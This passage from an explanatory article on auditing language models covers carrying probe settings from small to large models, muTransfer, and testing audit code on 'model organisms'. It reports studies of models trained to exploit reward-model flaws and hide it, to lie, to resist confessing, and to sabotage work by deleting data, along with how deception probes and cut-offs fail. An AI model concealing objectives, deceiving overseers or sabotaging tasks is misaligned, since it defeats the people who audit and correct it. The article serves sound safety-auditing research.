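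Manek disputes this. The probe's best AUROC in Qwen 2.5 went up and down with size, from 0.71 at 0.5B to 0.79 at 3B, 0.69 at 7B and 0.73 at 32B. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2B to 0.59 at 27B. Manek also simply asked the models whether each of 400 items came from a test or from real use:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 62% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% |
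| Gemma 2 27B | 51% |

The smaller Qwen model performs at chance and the larger one somewhat above it, as one would expect. In Gemma the order is reversed, with the smaller model above chance and no detectable effect in the larger one.

Manek argues that the trend in the earlier study looked smooth because the study typically included only one or two sizes per family. That is not quite fair, since it included five sizes of Gemma 3. It did leave out Qwen, because those models might have seen the test questions in training, which would make their results unreliable. Manek looked for signs of such memorisation and found none. The two studies also used different generations of Gemma, so both sets of results could be correct for the models tested. Manek's probe has the weakness described above, but the results from direct questions do not depend on the probe. Together the studies give a researcher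 little reason to predict a large model's awareness of tests from a formula, so she has to measure it.

A behaviour can also be missing because a model is well trained. Bonás and colleagues sampled 2,560 responses from Qwen 3.5 9B to harmful requests and found two unsafe tool calls, both from one group of related scenarios, compared with 1,715 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe for Qwen had a balanced accuracy of 97%, the highest for any model, but this figure depends on two examples. Llama is the more useful proxy for studying unsafe calls, although it is slightly smaller.

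Bonás and colleagues partly solved this problem with a compressed copy of the model, which stores each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. The compressed copies of Qwen and Ministral made more unsafe calls than the originals, which provided more examples. The researchers labelled requests by how the copy responded, combined these labels with the original model's activations, and got steering directions that worked about as well as those from the original's own responses. The compressed copy of Llama made fewer unsafe calls, so this method doesn't always help.

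A compressed copy of the full model deserves more attention as a stand-in. It has the same layers and width, but its weights need only a quarter of the memory, or about 35 gigabytes for a 70B model. Bonás and colleagues compressed only their smaller models and used only the copies' responses. Researchers would have to compare activations in both versions before they could develop probes on a compressed 70B model and trust the settings on the full one. For a closed model, the company would have to supply the copy.

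Other researchers avoid the problem of missing behaviour by training a model to show it.

### muTransfer, a rule for carrying settings over

Engineers who train language models have a similar problem with their settings. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training diverges. Trying twenty learning rates on a model with billions of weights is too expensive. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) described muTransfer, a method for tuning a small model and using the results to calculate the settings for a large one. They call the small model the proxy and the large one the target.

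A learning rate doesn't normally carry over from a small model to a larger one because the same rate changes the numbers inside a wider model more. Adam, a common training algorithm, changes every weight by about the learning rate, *η*, at each step. Each number in the next layer is a weighted sum of *n* numbers, where *n* is the model's width. If these numbers are each about 1 and all the changes push in the same direction, the sum moves by about *nη*. With *η* = 0.001, it moves by about 0.26 in a model of width 256 and by about 4.1 in one of width 4,096. To keep the movement the same in the wider model, the engineer has to divide the learning rate by 16.

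Different parts of the model need different corrections. The sum for an input layer doesn't run over the width, so its learning rate stays the same. This table shows the rule for a model trained with Adam whose width grows from 256 to 4,096:

| Weights | Learning rate | Variance of the random starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden weights | Divide by 16 | Divide by 16 |
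| Output weights | Divide by 16 | Divide by 256 |

In a transformer, engineers must also scale attention scores by 1/*d* instead of 1/√*d*, where *d* is the size of each head. The corrections work only when used together. If an engineer just lowers a single learning rate for the whole model, the hidden layers train properly but the input layer hardly learns.

Yang and colleagues tested the rule on a translation task, tuning a model with 4 million weights and using its settings for one with 40 million. Copying the settings made training diverge under the usual design, but under the new one the large model did slightly better than when it was tuned directly with the same amount of computing. They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, 168 times larger. Overall, the larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size,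 and tuning took only 7% as much computing as training. The tuning may not explain all of the improvement over GPT-3, because their model also used higher numerical precision and a different form of attention.

The rule has conditions, and the paper states them:

- The engineer has to build both models according to the rule before training.
- The proxy can't be too small. In the paper's experiments, settings generally carried over from a width of 256, a depth of 4 and 5,000 training steps upwards.
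- Settings that prevent a model from memorising its data, such as dropout and weight decay, don't carry over, because they depend on the amount of data too.
- The theory covers width. Transfer across depth is an experimental result, and it failed for one common arrangement of layers.

Later work has supported the practice more than the explanation. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) adds to the theory and lists extensions to depth and to other training algorithms. But in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that the rule's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of realistic training. After that, weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, keeps learning consistent across model sizes. They could largely replace the rule's corrections with a gentler start to training. So even a rule derived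 mathematically and tested on a large model may work for a different reason than its inventors thought, and it could fail where that reason is absent.

### What a rule for interpretability would need

Interpretability doesn't appear to have a comparable rule yet, only habits that researchers have found useful. One is to read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, which Boxo and colleagues proposed for deception probes. Kumar's results are consistent with that depth, but the intervals are wide enough to fit almost any other. Another is to measure steering strength in units of typical activations, as Bonás and colleagues do. In those units, the strength was the same for two Llama models but different for two Ministral models. The linear translation of steering vectors comes closest to a general method, but researchers have to refit it for each pair of models, using activations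 from both.

Yang and colleagues could derive a rule because they decided how to build both the proxy and the target. An auditor cannot expect to do the same, because she receives a model that someone else has finished training, perhaps on different data from her proxy and with a different tokeniser. Bello and colleagues suggest that developers could help by designing the models in a family so that their representations match. A company that wanted a good audit could go further and release a small model trained on the same data as its large private one, with the same tokeniser and design. This would reveal some of the design, but none of the large model's weights.

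Yang and colleagues point out that muTransfer is useful only because the best learning rate settles at a small model size while the model itself keeps changing as it grows. If the small model already computed the same thing as the large one, nobody would need to train the large one. Yang and colleagues leave open why the learning rate settles so early. Interpretability researchers want to know what the large model computes, which is the part that keeps changing. The settings they use may still follow a rule across model sizes, but muTransfer gives no reason to expect that their findings will.

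To test a proposed rule as Yang and colleagues did, researchers could choose a layer, strength and threshold on a small model, apply the rule, and run the large model with the resulting settings. They would then choose settings directly on the large model and compare the results. For a deception probe, the transferred settings might lower AUROC by 0.01 or by 0.4. The comparison should include a stress test as well as plain answers, because layers 27 and 34 of Gemma 3 27B differed only under stress. If the drop stayed small across several model families, an auditor could choose a probe's settings on an open model and use them on a closed one with some confidence.

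Until then, she should send the custodian the procedure for choosing the settings instead of the settings themselves. Her script can try every layer, use labelled examples to pick one, set the threshold on honest answers, and report the result on examples it hasn't used. That takes more computing on the large model, and the custodian has to allow it.

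## Testing audit code on models with a planted behaviour

When a deception probe flags nothing on an ordinary small model, the auditor can't tell whether the probe is broken or the model was honest. She would have the same problem on the large model, where more depends on the answer. To test the probe, she needs a model she already knows is deceptive. Researchers make such models by training an ordinary model further until it has a particular hidden behaviour, and call them model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

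### Anthropic's auditing game

Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. A chat model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to do this and to conceal it, then asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong with it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Three teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

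The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, also exploited flaws that its training had not covered. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count this behaviour among the best evidence that a model has really adopted its planted objective.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by questioning it. A single agent won 13% of the time, which rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic also used the game to develop them.

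Another of Anthropic's agents, which looks for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic also used it to audit Claude 4, but nobody could have counted the behaviours it missed, because they weren't planted.

An auditor needs to test her script on the original model as well as the one with the planted behaviour. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the open replication of Marks's model and to Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was trained from. Both answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?", although only the replication had one. An auditor who tested her script only on the replication would have counted that answer as a success.

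### AuditBench

AuditBench tests a method on 56 models, where the auditing game uses only one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, training two on conversations that demonstrate it and two on invented documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess to their behaviour. One model in each pair received weaker training, and the other received stronger training that included confessions as examples of what to avoid.

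An AI agent questioned each model through chat, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It finished with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, from many openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, from many openings | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
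| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote the openings for the three successful tools. Without that help, the same methods did no better than chatting.

Success also depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. An auditor who tried such a tool only on the easier group would overestimate how much it helps.

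The benchmark doesn't penalise the agent for false accusations, even if it makes nine wrong guesses, but false accusations matter in a real audit. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on them.

Sheshadri and colleagues also planted the behaviours in Qwen 3 14B. An auditor can run this smaller model on a single large graphics card.

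### Small models that give dangerous advice

Turner and colleagues (2025) trained even smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Such models also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which copies Turner's training settings, mentions relationship advice, gender roles and politics as examples of these subjects.

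*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often three models of this kind give misaligned responses to prompts outside the subject each was trained on. Across 1,344 responses per model, the rate was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial one and 27.3% for the sports one.

Most responses from a misaligned model are harmless, so an auditor has to label each one individually. If she labels every response from the medical model as bad, a perfect detector will appear to catch only 26.8% of them, and she may spend days looking for a nonexistent bug.

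An analyst also has to decide which responses to count. Training can damage a model so that it produces nonsense, which is different from bad advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) therefore counts a response only if it is both coherent and misaligned. For a model trained on insecure code, these made up 4.8% of all responses and 6.6% of the coherent ones, so two correct scripts can report different rates for the same model if they divide by different totals.

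That study also used a set of good medical advice that Turner and colleagues had matched to the bad advice. A model trained on the good set is a useful control. If a detector flags both this model and the one trained on bad advice, it is probably detecting medical training instead of misalignment.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

A method that finds planted behaviours could still miss natural ones. The best evidence for this worry is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), in which Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 planted-behaviour models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including six of Turner's. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each model and the model it was finetuned from. For each of the first five tokens, they then averaged the difference in activations across the texts.

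The differences revealed the planted behaviour even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers steered the financial model with its own difference, the model answered a request for a joke with a tip about high-growth stocks. An AI agent with the differences and five prompts per model identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts per model but no differences did so for 39%.

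Minder and colleagues think the cause is narrow training data. If every example is about finance, a model can improve by leaning towards finance all the time, even on text about something else. Ordinary chat training covers many subjects and left little or no trace of this kind. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. The extra text also weakened some of the planted beliefs, so a more realistic model may show its planted behaviour more weakly.

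This advantage doesn't help every method. To compute the differences, the auditor needs the model from before the training, which a company may not give her. Deception probes, which read one model at a time, seem to detect planted lies poorly. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and compared them with ordinary models told to lie. They scored each detector by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. A standard probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on planted ones. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on planted ones.

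An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the planted lies, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

A model can say something false without lying, because it may have come to believe the statement or learned to say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven earlier families of planted-behaviour models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They tested their own models with tasks that require the belief but don't mention it. For example, the French translation of "I went to the bakery" depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models used the planted gender in 78% of such tasks.

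*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that a probe can catch a model that knows it is lying but miss one that is sincere. A probe's failure on a model with a planted behaviour is therefore ambiguous unless someone has checked what the model believes.

Nobody has a large set of naturally deceptive models for comparison. The closest substitute may be models that learn to cheat on programming tasks during training and then misbehave in unrelated tests. Anthropic reported this effect in its own models, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tries to reproduce it with open tools. Until more such models exist, an auditor should test the audit code on several models with planted behaviours, trained by different methods and preferably with unrelated text mixed into the training data.

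### One deception probe in six stages

Suppose an auditor wants to look for deception in Llama 3.1 70B, which runs on a remote service. Her script does the following:

1. It instructs the model to answer some questions honestly and others with lies.
2. It averages the activations over the tokens of each answer.
3. It fits a probe to these averages.
4. It sets a cut-off that 1% of harmless answers exceed.
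5. It scores the model's answers to the audit questions and reports how many exceed the cut-off.

She can test it in six stages, which become slower and more realistic.

| Stage | A bug it catches | A bug it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fake tensors | Averages over the wrong dimension | Includes filler tokens in the average |
| Random-weight model | Includes filler tokens | Omits the marker that ends the user's turn |
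| Small trained model | Omits the marker | Includes the instruction to lie in the average |
| Planted-behaviour model | Includes the instruction | Saves every token's activations |
| Short remote trial | Saves every token's activations | Sets the cut-off slightly too low |
| Full run | Sets the cut-off slightly too low | Ignores the end of long answers |

Fake tensors are enough to reveal that the script averages over the model's width instead of the tokens, because an answer of 200 tokens then yields 200 numbers where the probe expects 8,192, and the script stops. But if the script pads shorter answers with filler tokens to process several together, and includes the filler in the average, the result still has the right shape and fake tensors don't reveal the error.

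An auditor can use a random-weight model to check whether the filler added to short answers affects their scores. She scores a short answer alone, then again alongside a long one. The two scores should match, apart from rounding, whatever the weights are. She can't use this model to detect a missing marker between the question and the answer, because it produces gibberish with or without the marker.

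A small trained model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, may continue writing the question if the marker is missing, which she will notice when she reads a few answers. She should avoid the very smallest models, since every probe in *Telling FIBS* scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. This stage misses a bug that makes her results look better. If the script averages over the instruction as well as the answer, the probe can separate lies from honest answers perfectly by detecting the words of the instruction.

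A planted-behaviour model lies without being told to, so a probe that only recognises the instruction to lie will probably do no better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues found that correct probes can also do badly here, so a low score is a reason to look for a bug but doesn't prove there is one. A researcher who runs the model on her own machine may not notice that the script saves the activations of every token and averages them at the end.

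In a short remote trial, 20 answers of 200 tokens each produce more than 5 gigabytes of activations, so the researcher moves the averaging to the server. But 20 harmless answers are too few to check the cut-off. If the cut-off flags 5% of harmless answers instead of 1%, there is still a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it flags none of the 20.

The full run should include at least 1,000 harmless answers that the script didn't use to set the cut-off. If the script flagged about 50 of them instead of 10, that would reveal the mistake. But suppose the script reads only the first 512 tokens of each answer to save memory, and every answer in her tests was shorter than that. The script would then miss a lie at the end of a longer answer from the large model, and no error would appear. She could have caught this by adding a long answer with a known lie in its last sentence, just as an OpenSAFELY researcher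 can add a patient who moves.

### A cut-off that fails on the target

If a probe has passed the earlier stages, its most likely fault is a cut-off from the wrong model. In this invented example, the auditor refits the probe on the target but leaves the proxy's cut-off in the script. The probe's direction has length 1 in both models, but the target's activations are 1.5 times as large as the proxy's, so the probe's scores on the target are also 1.5 times as large.

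On the proxy, harmless answers have an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the cut-off is

*2 + 2.33 × 1 = 4.33*

On the target, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The old cut-off is only (4.33 − 3)/1.5 = 0.89 standard deviations above the average, so about 19% of harmless answers exceed it. In an audit of 100,000 honest answers, she would get about 19,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

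To repair this, she runs harmless prompts on the target and calculates the cut-off again:

*3 + 2.33 × 1.5 = 6.5*

The false-alarm rate returns to 1%. The detection rate depends on how deceptive answers score on the target, which she can't learn from harmless prompts. On the proxy, deceptive answers scored 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe caught 95% of them. The table shows two possibilities for the target, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. In case A, deceptive scores rise in proportion, to an average of 9. In case B, the target represents deception differently and the average is only 5.

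| Invented example | Cut-off | Harmless answers flagged | Lies caught, case A | Lies caught, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, old cut-off | 4.33 | 19% | over 99% | 67% |
| Target, new cut-off | 6.5 | 1% | 95% | 16% |

The harmless answers are identical whether the probe catches nearly every lie or misses five out of six. If the full run flags no more than the expected 1%, the auditor doesn't know which probe she used.

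A simpler correction is to subtract the median score of a harmless control set, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) does to compare 2,000 deception probes. That wouldn't be enough here, because the target model's scores are more spread out. With the cut-off at 2.33 above the median in both models, about 6% of the target's harmless answers would still exceed it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code wrongly set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole answer by the average of its token scores. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

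This can happen when long answers dominate the tokens. Suppose 98 harmless answers have 500 tokens each and low scores, while two have five tokens each and high scores. The two high-scoring answers are 2% of the answers but contain only 0.02% of the tokens, so a cut-off that 1% of tokens exceed can be far below both of their scores. Both answers would then be flagged, making the real false-alarm rate at least 2%. Counting the flags on a fresh set of harmless answers would have revealed the error.

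Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what recalibration costs. They studied detectors that read a model's internals to recognise jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. Their cut-offs came from tidy, curated instructions and should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. (The prompts changed here and the models stayed the same, so this is evidence about calibration, not about moving between models.)

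Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, the detector's average detection rate across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of one kind, although its AUROC for that kind was 0.918. Tehabsim and colleagues could measure these losses because they had a set of labelled attacks to run on every model.

A strict cut-off doesn't always reduce detection so much. In *Telling FIBS*, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each model flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a separate AI monitor did.

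To measure the detection rate on the target, the auditor needs known lies from the target. She can instruct it to lie, but probes that catch prompted lies may miss other lies. A better test is to plant a behaviour in a copy of the target, but if the model is closed, only the company can do this. In 2026 Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and used them in a blind auditing game. These models mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic, but Anthropic had not trained them to hide their sabotage.

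An outside auditor could ask for both the original model and a copy with a planted behaviour, without being told which is which, then recalibrate her script on each and run it. This would give her a detection rate for a model of the right size and design. The rate would apply only to the planted behaviour, since a natural one could be easier or harder to detect.
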